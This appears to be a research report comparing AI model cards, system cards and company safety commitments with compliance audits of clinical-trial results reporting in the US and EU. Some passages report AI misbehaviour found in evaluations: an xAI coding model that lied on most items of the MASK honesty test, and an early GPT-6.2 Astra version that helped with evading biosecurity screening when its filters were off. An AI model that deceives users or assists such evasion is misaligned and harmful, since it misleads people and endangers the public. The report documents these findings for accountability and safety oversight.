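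A score can also be correct but misleading. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained the same model repeatedly to detect false answers, changing only the random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the training examples. Most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required level, and several of those did little better than guessing. A card with the score of one good run would be accurate for the file on the hub, but it would mislead a hospital that trained a model the same way on its own records and expected the same result. Of 198 cards that Choi and colleagues drew at random from popular fine-tuned models, 73% gave test results, but only three covered more than one training run and none reported how often runs failed.

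### Training data

Claims about training data are the hardest to check. According to Jewitt and colleagues, only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in the machine-readable metadata. For the other models, outsiders usually have no claim to test and no records to test one against.

Even careful developers may not know everything that went into a model. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, used an AI agent to read the papers, cards and code for four unusually open releases. They reconstructed 1,060 dependencies, meaning other models and datasets that had shaped these releases. The documents sometimes contradicted one another, and the developers had not known about some dependencies.

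SmolLM3's training data included a mathematics dataset that its creators had filtered using a classifier derived from material under Meta's Llama licence. Olmo 3's developers trained it on data derived from IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, and also used IFEval to evaluate it. A reader who saw only the score might mistake it for performance on unfamiliar questions.

The agent could find only what someone had disclosed, so 1,060 is a minimum. A secretive developer would appear to have fewer dependencies and contradictions, which makes this kind of audit a poor way to rank companies.

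### Cards that are useless without being false

Many faulty cards contain no false statements. Some still contain placeholder text. Kadasi and colleagues found that 23% of the sentiment models had unclear output names, such as Label0, Label1 and Label2, so a user couldn't tell which one meant "positive".

*Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) collected cards for the 10,000 most-downloaded models and found that some were barely altered copies of existing cards. If the developer of a compressed or fine-tuned model copies the parent model's card, the test results on it are for the parent, not the new model.

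General disclaimers, such as the warnings about harmful content that Chae and colleagues criticised, are usually true, but they apply to almost any language model.

Cards and files can also fall out of date. The developers of AraBERT, an Arabic language model, fixed a problem in their GitHub repository on 12 March 2020. The Hugging Face page received no new weights or documentation until 7 July, and it still didn't show whether the new file included the fix, according to *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025).

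It is unclear how common outdated cards are. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that only 25.81% of 52,227 models had ever had their documentation files changed, but a card doesn't need updating if the model never changes. Some cards are edited after release. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that, as a model ages, developers' changes shift from the weights towards the documentation and settings.

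### Does pressure for complete cards produce empty text?

The argument is that pressure produces empty text because a developer can fill in a field in a minute but may need days of testing to find the right answer. Completeness scores could therefore rise without users learning anything new.

Some of the evidence fits this argument. Licences are among the fields that developers fill in most often, yet more than half of the dataset labels that the Data Provenance Initiative checked were wrong. Developers are also short of time. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who published models, and they cited time pressure as a reason for incomplete documentation. The 95 users in the survey coped by comparing several sources and testing models themselves. Only about 7% of the invited publishers and 5% of the invited users took part, so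 the answers may not be typical.

Automatic templates can easily make a card look complete. Choi and colleagues found that 65% of randomly chosen cards listed training settings, compared with 34% of cards for the 100 most popular models. Training software had automatically written half of the randomly chosen cards. An auditor who judged cards by whether they listed training settings would conclude that the less popular models had better documentation.

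Those settings are probably accurate, though, because the software copies them from the training run. They are useful for repeating the training, even if they don't describe the model's weaknesses.

None of these studies compares cards before and after a requirement was imposed. The placeholders, copied text and disclaimers all appeared on a hub where cards are voluntary, so pressure can't be their only cause. Blank fields also cause problems. In the Data Provenance Initiative's sample, 677 datasets allowed commercial use but had no licence label on Hugging Face, and a cautious company would have avoided them unnecessarily. Pressure to fill in those labels could have helped if contributors copied the right licence.

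Developers are most likely to write empty text about limitations and unsuitable uses, because an honest answer takes work and an outsider can't easily tell whether they did that work. The risk is smaller for parent models and licence files, because a program can compare the card with the repository's contents.

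## Do the largest AI developers keep their own documentation promises?

The largest AI developers partly keep their documentation promises. The leading American developers now publish long safety reports on their main models, often on the day of release, but many companies that made the same promises have done much less. Hobbyists may leave a model card blank because they lack time, but companies with large staffs and legal departments have usually chosen what to leave out, and the wording of their promises often allows it.

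### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the sixth commitment is to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover safety evaluations, significant limitations, societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

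In the July text, the commitment covers only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, so a company that released a model slightly weaker than the best one owed no report. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Companies have to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests only as far as they themselves judge it "responsible" to do so. The text sets no deadline for a report.

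At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to a second set of promises, and others joined later. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats the White House wording almost exactly. Companies promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities", limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses.

The main new duty was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a company policy on which risks would be intolerable, how the company will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. It covers future models in general, while a system card reports on a particular model. Companies may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information if the harm would outweigh the benefit to society, but they should still share those details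 with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Their method drew on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which ranks developers by how much they disclose. They scored all 16 companies on documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest (83%) and Apple lowest (13%).

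Seven of the indicators concern public reporting, where the average was 64%. Four of them show where the gaps are:

| What the company had to report | Companies that did so, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Unsuitable uses | 15 |
| Societal risks | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |

The five companies that reported safety evaluations were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. As on Hugging Face, developers were more willing to describe what a model can do than what might go wrong. The exception is unsuitable uses, which hobbyists rarely list but large companies probably cover in usage policies that their lawyers want anyway.

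Only Anthropic met all seven reporting indicators. OpenAI scored high overall but missed the indicators on limitations and suitable uses. The researchers gave credit only for limitations specific to the model, not for a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

A company can lose points without breaking a promise. Most of the eight commitments don't require publication, so a company could have kept them privately and still scored zero. The sixth does, but the researchers scored each company's flagship model even if it wasn't powerful enough to fall within the original scope. Some of the companies hardly develop models at all. The figure of five out of 16 is therefore a good measure of disclosure, but it probably overstates how many companies broke their promises.

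It is also unclear how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, because Wang and colleagues had no scores from before the commitments. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish their documents before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

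The companies' own accounts are not enough to establish whether they kept their promises. Meta considered that publishing material about its models met its commitment to share information with governments and other companies. The researchers disagreed because that commitment called for more than public disclosure. They preferred Anthropic's web page, which lists each of the company's commitments beside the steps it has taken, but they did not treat the page as proof of compliance.

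### A newer and broader assessment

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected the evidence, and seven outside experts gave the grades. Two of the six areas bear on documentation:

| Company | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
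|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |

The risk-assessment grade is more useful than the information-sharing grade because it covers tests that companies have run on their current flagship models. The information-sharing grade also counts things other than disclosure, such as a company's stance on regulation, whether it returned the institute's survey (xAI and DeepSeek did not), and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company could therefore publish a thorough system card and still get a poor grade.

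Even so, the gap between the top three and the rest appears in both columns, and Wang and colleagues found a similar one. In their study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Meta was one of the six, but its grades in the 2026 index are well below those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### The deadline for safety frameworks

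The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check because it had a deadline. As of November 2025, nine months after that deadline, eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories: MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai.

Some of the other 12 published a document on time but supplied much of its content late. xAI published a draft in February 2025 that was largely placeholders and a fuller version in August, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks such policies. An auditor who checked only that a document existed would have counted xAI as on time.

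The frameworks themselves promise little that outsiders can verify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores were to be expected, since those industries have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of what a typical framework lacks is something at least one other AI company has already committed to.

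Vague language is the larger problem for anyone checking compliance. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and a company that has promised only to consider a pause can hardly break that promise.

The Seoul text also lets companies rewrite their frameworks if they publish their reasons, but Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. Few readers would notice these changes unless the company published a list of revisions. According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold.

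### Reports that came late, thin or not at all

In July 2025, Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 had 17 pages. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an evidence sheet for an earlier edition of its index, counted two pages on ordinary safety evaluations and eight on severe risks, including half a page on tests by outsiders. Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, with the next one due after the 2.5 series became generally available. Under that schedule, the fullest account of a model comes out after many people have already used it in preview.

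A dispute arose in February 2026 over when an updated model needs a new report. On 12 February Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed the model's safety.

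Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later and gave it a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, and that people had therefore been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days. The timing and the jump in scores make this plausible, but Google has not confirmed it. If Google did run further tests, it failed only to publish them.

A company can also publish a card on time but obscure an important fact in it. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released the same month, as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability. In the introduction to the model's safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that they might not appear to meet the standard in its own framework. OpenAI argued that the framework was ambiguous and required those safeguards only for models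 that could also act independently for long periods. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler found no ambiguity. No independent body could rule on the question before the release.

A company's own published figures sometimes show that it broke its rules. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. It argued that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do. Outsiders could object only because xAI had published both the limit and the score, so the disclosure was useful even though xAI did not comply.

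### Reports on the current flagship models

In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are publishing long reports close to their models' release dates. Anthropic released its latest models on 9 November, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Two days later, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) was already reviewing the system card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has the same date as GPT-6.2 Astra's release. Google has published *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and a shorter post on the same model, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google's strongest model is a different one, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced in *Gemini 4 Carbon* on 28 October.

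| Model | Release | System card or safety report | Safety tests reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November 2026 | 11 November 2026 at the latest | Yes, including biological threats, cybersecurity and agent safety |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | Yes, including biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October 2026 (safety post on 13 October) | October 2026 | Yes, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and cybersecurity |
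| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Introduced 28 October, available 10 November 2026 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

"Not confirmed" means that Google may still have published a report on Carbon. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek are not in the table, but their current models may also have cards. The 2026 index grades are a better guide for those three companies.

OpenAI has previously published a system card on the same day as the model. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, the day OpenAI released that model. It includes alignment tests by two outside organisations, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

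Outside testers can check part of a company's account. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. The public summary appeared on 2 December, about two weeks after the release.

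Companies document AI products much less often than the models underlying them. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an audit of 30 leading AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel. Only four had their own formal safety and evaluation documents. Users can learn little from the underlying model's system card about what an agent may do with access to their email or bank account.

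### Reasons for withholding information

Security is the strongest reason to withhold details. A full account of how a model helped with a biological weapon, or how a company guards its model weights, could help an attacker. Most of the companies Wang and colleagues scored disclosed nothing about protecting their weights, and the researchers accept that complete openness could weaken that protection. But at least one company had met each of their indicators on the subject, so others could probably disclose more without much danger. The reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all cover biological risks, which suggests a company can publish its conclusions and leave out the dangerous details.

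Competition is harder for outsiders to assess as a reason for withholding information, because only the company knows how much a disclosure would hurt it. The Seoul text allows companies to protect sensitive commercial information. This exception is more convincing for training methods, which a rival could copy, than for a list of the model's failures. Companies that use it also have a duty to share the withheld details with trusted bodies, but the public can't easily tell whether they have done so. Wang and colleagues gave only Anthropic and OpenAI credit for sharing non-public information with the US government, based on agreements that gave its AI Safety Institute access to their models.

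Other explanations are that the model is only for coding or is a new mode of an old model. Either may be true, but neither shows that the model is safe, and the company chooses the label. A promise to publish a report for any model offered to the public, on the day of its release, would leave less room for such arguments.

Stricter promises can create a different problem by giving a company a reason to interpret its capability tests generously. Anthropic's former policy required it to slow down if a model crossed certain capability thresholds before the safeguards were ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. Readers of a system card usually cannot tell whether such pressure affected how a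 company interpreted its tests.

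## What happened when clinical-trial reporting became a legal duty?

The legal duty to post clinical-trial results in the United States has probably increased reporting, but sponsors have missed the deadline for most trials. In the two most careful audits, sponsors reported results on time for about 40% of covered trials, and on time or late for 64% to 69%. Early compliance with Europe's newer law has been little better, with just under half of the first trials fully reported on time.

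FDAAA is much less open to interpretation than AI companies' White House and Seoul commitments, so sponsors who fail to report can't easily argue that they weren't required to.

### From a voluntary registry to a legal duty

The US National Library of Medicine opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of trials, in 2000. At first it mainly helped patients with serious illnesses find trials of experimental drugs, as Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025) explain in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that weren't in a public registry. In 2007, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA) made it a legal duty to register many trials and post their results. The registry began accepting results in 2008.

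Sponsors and researchers argued over which trials the law covered. A regulation called the Final Rule settled most of those arguments, but it took effect only in January 2017, almost a decade after the law. It also extended the duty to products the FDA had not approved and specified the fines for failing to report. Leaders of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, predicted "rapid increases" in reporting, according to the University of Oxford.

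The scope of the duty was still in dispute. Government agencies had interpreted the Final Rule's requirements as applying only to trials that finished after it took effect. A federal judge in New York ruled that they also covered trials completed as early as 2007, as The Scientist reported in *Judge Rules Unreported Clinical Trial Data Must Be Made Public*.

### Covered trials, deadlines and delays

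An applicable clinical trial is broadly one that tests an FDA-regulated drug, biologic or device, has a link to the United States and is past phase 1. The law excludes observational studies and small feasibility studies of devices. It also excludes most trials of surgical techniques and talking therapies, according to the Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*. Califf and colleagues, writing for the FDA, report that the law covers under 15% of registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023. Reporting is therefore still voluntary under FDAAA for most of the registry.

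The law requires the trial's "responsible party" to report. This is usually the sponsor, who initiated and controls the trial, although the sponsor can designate the lead researcher instead. A funder that is not also the sponsor has no duty under the law.

Mayo-Wilson, Heyward and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical trial registration and reporting*, list what sponsors must post. It includes:

- results for every primary and secondary outcome (the measurements that the trial set out to make);
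- all deaths and serious adverse events, plus any other adverse event that affected at least 5% of participants;
- the participants' age and gender and, if the researchers collected it, their race or ethnicity.

The Final Rule also required sponsors to submit the trial's protocol and statistical analysis plan. Sponsors enter the results in standardized tables, and library staff review each submission before posting it.

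The deadline is one year after the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement of the primary outcome. Suppose a company tests an approved asthma drug and the last participant comes in for that measurement on 10 March 2025. The company must submit results by 10 March 2026, even if it keeps following the participants for years. If it submits them that April, an auditor will count the trial as reported but late.

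A sponsor seeking approval for a new product, or for a new use of an old one, can delay reporting its results by filing a certificate before the deadline. The Bennett Institute says this can add up to two years, while Califf and colleagues put the limit at two years after primary completion. Sponsors can also request an extension for "good cause" or a waiver.

### The compliance record

The first audit, Prayle, Hurley and Smyth's (2012) *Compliance with mandatory reporting of clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found results for only 163 of the 738 trials (22%) it classed as subject to mandatory reporting. The researchers searched the registry on 19 January 2011 for trials completed in 2009, then removed phase 1 trials, trials without a US site and others outside the law, which left 1,465. Sponsors at that time had to report only if the FDA had already approved the product, so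 the researchers looked up each drug in the agency's database to identify the 738.

Prayle and colleagues describe the 22% as trials that reported within a year. However, they appear to have counted any results posted by the day of their search, one to two years after the trials ended, so some of the 22% may have reported late.

The FDA disputed the figure, saying the sample included exempt trials and some that had finished before the law took effect (Hawkes 2012, *FDA disagrees with BMJ study*). Prayle and colleagues had acknowledged that they might have misclassified some trials. In their stricter check of 347 trials that identified every drug by brand name, which made approval easier to confirm, 28% had results. Exempt trials could explain part of the shortfall, but probably not most of it.

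In a later and much larger study, *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2015), Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues used an algorithm to find 13,327 trials that had ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and were "highly likely" to fall under the law. Only 13.4% had posted results within 12 months, and 38.3% had done so by September 2013.

That sample also included many trials with no duty to report. After reviewing some of the trials more closely, the researchers estimated that 45% of industry-funded trials were not required to post results, compared with 6% of those funded by the NIH and 9% of those funded by other government or academic institutions. Industry funded about two-thirds of the sample, so roughly a third of all the trials may have been exempt. Excluding the exempt trials would raise the on-time rate to only about 20%, even if every timely report came from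 a trial that had to report.

The Final Rule tied the definition of a covered trial to specific fields in the registry, which made later audits more reliable. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) began with all 316,342 trials in the registry on 16 September 2019. They excluded trials that the law didn't cover, trials that weren't yet due and 666 trials with certificates of delay. Of the 4,209 trials left, 1,722 (40.9%) had reported results on time and 2,686 (63.8%) had reported them at all. The median time to report was 424 days, or 59 days past the deadline. The on-time rate had not improved since July 2018, six months after the first trials fell due.

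DeVito and Goldacre (2021) repeated the exercise in January 2021 in *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*. By then, 8,863 trials were due to report results; 39.5% had reported on time, and 68.8% had reported at all.

More recent figures measure only whether results have been reported. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (Malički, Nachev et al., 2025) cites a figure of 78% from Oxford's public tracker for April 2025. The paper describes this as reporting within a year, but the figure probably includes late reports, because it is far above the earlier on-time rates. In April 2026, the FDA announced that 29.6% of trials that were past their deadline and very likely covered by the law had no results in the registry (*FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Trial Results*,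 2026).

| Source | Data from | Trials counted | On time | At any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prayle and colleagues | January 2011 | 738 trials of approved drugs, completed in 2009 | 22%, perhaps including late reports | Not given separately |
| Anderson and colleagues | September 2013 | 13,327 trials that ended from 2008 to 2012 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| DeVito and colleagues | September 2019 | 4,209 trials due under the Final Rule | 40.9% | 63.8% |
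| DeVito and Goldacre | January 2021 | 8,863 trials due under the Final Rule | 39.5% | 68.8% |
| Malički and colleagues, citing the Oxford tracker | April 2025 | 25,691 trials | Unclear | 78% |
| FDA | Announced April 2026 | Trials very likely covered and past the deadline | Not given | 70.4% |

### Why these figures are not one trend

Part of the rise in on-time reporting shown in the table, from 13.4% in 2013 to 40.9% in 2019, comes from removing exempt trials from the denominator. Anderson and colleagues included many trials that didn't have to report, while DeVito and colleagues had a clearer definition and left out trials with certificates of delay. The law also changed between the two studies, when the Final Rule extended it to trials of unapproved products.

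The share of trials that have reported "at any time" has a different problem because it tends to rise as trials get older. If every sponsor posted its results three years after completion, the share would be 0% in an audit at two years and 100% in an audit at four, with no change in sponsors' behaviour.

The audits of 2019 and 2021 are the best pair to compare, since they used nearly the same method. The share reported at any time rose by five percentage points, while the share reported on time fell slightly. The later sample should contain almost all of the earlier one, so subtracting one from the other gives a rough rate for the trials that fell due in between:

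(3,499 − 1,722) ÷ (8,863 − 4,209) = 1,777 ÷ 4,654 ≈ 38%

Sponsors were therefore no more likely to report newly due trials on time than the first ones. The other figure rose at least partly because sponsors posted old results late, which still helps patients and doctors.

The apparent drop from 78% in 2025 to 70.4% in 2026 is just as unreliable. The FDA doesn't give the number of trials it counted or their dates, and it can use confidential information from sponsors to decide whether a trial is covered. The drop more likely comes from counting a different set of trials than from a sudden fall in reporting.

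Studies designed to compare reporting before and after a rule change are more informative. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, George Tidmarsh, then director of the FDA's drug centre, describes one that he co-authored. It found that reporting improved after the Final Rule, particularly among NIH-funded trials, though many trials still did not comply. At the same time as the Final Rule, the NIH introduced its own reporting policy for the trials it funds, so the rule may not account for all of the improvement.

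*Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* examined 183 trials behind new heart and diabetes drugs that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2014. Sponsors had registered 70% of the trials from before FDAAA and all of those from after it. The share published in journals rose from 89% to 97%, and the share of published accounts that agreed with the FDA reviewers' reading of the results rose from 84% to 97%. However, journals began requiring registration only two years before the law, so their rule may explain some of the improvement. The study also provides little evidence about failed drugs, whose results companies have more reason to withhold, because every trial in the sample supported an approved drug.

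### Required and voluntary reporting in the same registry

In 2011, Prayle and colleagues estimated the mandate's effect another way, by comparing covered trials with other trials in the same registry. They found results for 22% of the 738 trials with a duty to report and for 10% of 727 similar trials without one. Most of the exempt trials had no duty to report because the FDA had not approved the product. The difference was modest but unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 7.8 to 15.5 percentage points).

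A more recent study of a single class of drugs found a much wider gap. In *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, Šaler, Viđak and Puljak (2024) examined trials of SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that doctors now also use for heart failure. By November 2022, 811 trials had passed their primary completion date. FDAAA covered 124 of them, and 110 of those had results. The researchers report rates of 88% for covered trials and 22% for the others.

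The 22% rate for voluntary reporting is slightly too low, because it divides the 177 voluntary reports by all 811 trials. Dividing by the 687 trials that the law did not cover gives about 26%. The 88% rate for covered trials is also a little low, because five of the 14 without results were withdrawn before enrolling anyone and had nothing to report. Excluding those five gives 92%.

Even after these corrections, the law can't be credited with the whole gap, because covered and uncovered trials had different kinds of sponsors and different purposes. Sponsors posted results for 46.1% of trials with industry funding and 11.2% of the rest. If companies ran a larger share of the covered trials than of the uncovered ones, some of the gap would exist without the law. Many trials in the study were phase 1 trials, which FDAAA excludes and which sponsors may consider less worth publishing. Covered trials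 also need a link to the United States, and a hospital elsewhere may have registered its trial without planning to post results on the registry.

The SGLT2 trials are also an unusually favourable case for the law, because three successful drugs accounted for three-quarters of them and the researchers counted results even if they were posted late. In the whole registry, 63.8% of covered trials had reported results by 2019, on time or late.

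Voluntary reporting also varies widely. Malički and colleagues studied 1,091 trials linked to seven California universities, with primary completion dates from 2014 to 2017. Only 92 had a legal duty to report, but 500 had posted summary results. Even if all 92 were among the 500, about 41% of the other trials had posted results without FDAAA requiring it, well above the 26% for SGLT2 trials. Some researchers may have been meeting a funder's condition, so "voluntary" here means only that FDAAA did not apply.

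A mandate might also encourage disclosure beyond the trials it covers. Among SGLT2 trials without a duty to post their protocols and related documents, four had posted them before the Final Rule took effect and 87 did afterwards. The increase might reflect a change in what sponsors considered normal, or only the registry's new upload fields, which would have made posting easier for everyone.

The mandate probably increased reporting, but none of these comparisons shows by how much. A better test would compare similar trials from the same sponsors, some covered by the mandate and some not.

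### Which sponsors comply

Companies comply more often than universities, although they have a clearer commercial reason to hide bad results. DeVito and colleagues found that industry sponsors reported on time for 50% of their trials, other non-government sponsors for 34%, and US government bodies for 31%, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *Study Shows More Than Half of United States Clinical Trials Fail*. Prayle and colleagues found a wider gap in 2011, when 40% of trials funded only by industry had results, compared with 9% of the rest.

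A sponsor's size matters even more. In the 2021 audit, on-time reporting rose steadily with the number of trials that a sponsor had registered:

| Trials registered by the sponsor | Share reported on time |
|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | 19.4% |
| 12 to 220 | 29.7% |
| 221 to 987 | 47.2% |
| 988 to 3,341 | 66.5% |

The pattern holds after adjustment for other differences between trials, such as phase and location. In the 2020 study, industry sponsors' odds of reporting on time (the chance of doing so divided by the chance of not doing so) were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. The largest sponsors' odds were about twelve times those of the smallest.

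Staffing is a likely reason. Large companies have departments that handle regulatory paperwork, as Tidmarsh points out, while at a university the job may fall to a researcher who has never done it. A survey by Mayo-Wilson and colleagues found that only 35% of academic organisations had a policy on reporting results, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. Califf and colleagues summarise interviews with trial staff in which the main obstacle was confusion about the requirements and the submission process.

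The NIH requires results from every trial as a condition of funding, including early-phase trials that FDAAA does not cover. But only about half of the NIH-funded trials from 2019 to 2022 posted results on time, according to *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols*.

Companies also use the legal ways to delay reporting more often. They sponsored 1,204 of the 1,354 trials with delay requests in the 2021 audit. Companies meet the deadline more often than universities do, but when they miss it, their trials are more likely to stay unreported. Universities may just be slow, while some of the companies may have gone out of business or decided not to report.

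The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". But the agency's announcement gives no figures on how many of the missing results are unfavourable, and the poor reporting records of universities and government bodies suggest that concealment is only part of the problem.

Small trial sponsors may be a better guide than large ones to how AI developers would respond to a legal duty. Most uploaders on a public hub have no compliance department, and a research group or hobbyist could be unable to comply with a rule that large companies can follow with their existing staff.

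### Which duties they meet

Posting results is the duty that sponsors neglect most. DeVito and Goldacre compared it with four others:

| Duty | Trials it applied to | Share that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the protocol and statistical plan with the results | 5,449 | 99.1% |
| Register within 21 days of enrolling the first participant | 27,645 | 88.4% |
| Check the registry entry at least once a year | 16,709 | 75.6% |
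| Request any delay before the results are due | 1,354 | 66.0% |
| Post results within a year | 8,863 | 39.5% |

The 99.1% covers only trials whose full results were already in the registry. Of the 3,414 due trials without full results, only 107 had any documents. So across all due trials, at most about 62% had supplied what the public needs to compare a trial's plan with its outcome.

Still, sponsors who post results almost never leave the documents out. Sponsors have already written them, and attaching a file takes little extra work. For trials that began after the Final Rule took effect, 100% of posted results included the documents, possibly because the submission system doesn't let sponsors finish without them.

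Registering a trial also takes fairly little work, and a researcher who skips it may be unable to publish in a major journal. Reporting results takes more work, and by the time they are due, the funding may have ended and the staff may have moved on. Developers on Hugging Face likewise tend to skip the parts of a card that take the most work.

### Europe's new register

Since 2022, a European Union regulation has required sponsors of most drug trials to post a scientific summary and a plain-language summary of their results in a new register, the Clinical Trials Information System. They have 12 months from the end of the trial, or six months for trials in children, unless they get an extension in advance.

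Bruckner led the first audit of the new register and describes it in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*. The audit covered the first 234 trials with results due. Of these, 116 (49.6%) had fully reported on time, another 20 had reported late, and 98 had not fully reported.

Health Action International (2026), a campaign group, sorted the 98 trials by what was missing in an open letter to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which runs the register. Forty-seven trials had no scientific summary, and four had one but lacked the plain-language version. The other 47 had a document that was supposed to contain results but left out the number of participants, the data for a primary outcome, or both. For some trials, readers couldn't tell whether anyone had enrolled.

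A program that checked only whether a trial had a scientific summary would have passed 187 of the 234 trials (80%), but only 136 (58%) had fully reported, including those that reported late. The difference arose because sponsors could upload any PDF and, according to Bruckner, regulators never checked the contents. The American registry requires standard tables, and its staff review them. DeVito and colleagues note that earlier research found the results on that registry generally good and in many respects more complete than the matching journal articles. Counting README files on Hugging Face has the same weakness as counting the European PDFs, because neither count checks what the files contain.

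The sponsors did much better on registration. More than 99% of the expected registration data was present for the same 234 trials, according to STAT's *A key European clinical trial registry lacks complete and timely results*.

These results are early. The register now holds more than 8,400 relevant trials, most of them unfinished or only recently completed. The first trials whose results fell due were necessarily short or stopped early, so they may not be typical. A 2018 audit of Europe's older register found 49.5% compliance. This is close to the new figure, but probably by coincidence, since the two studies covered different rules and different kinds of trial.

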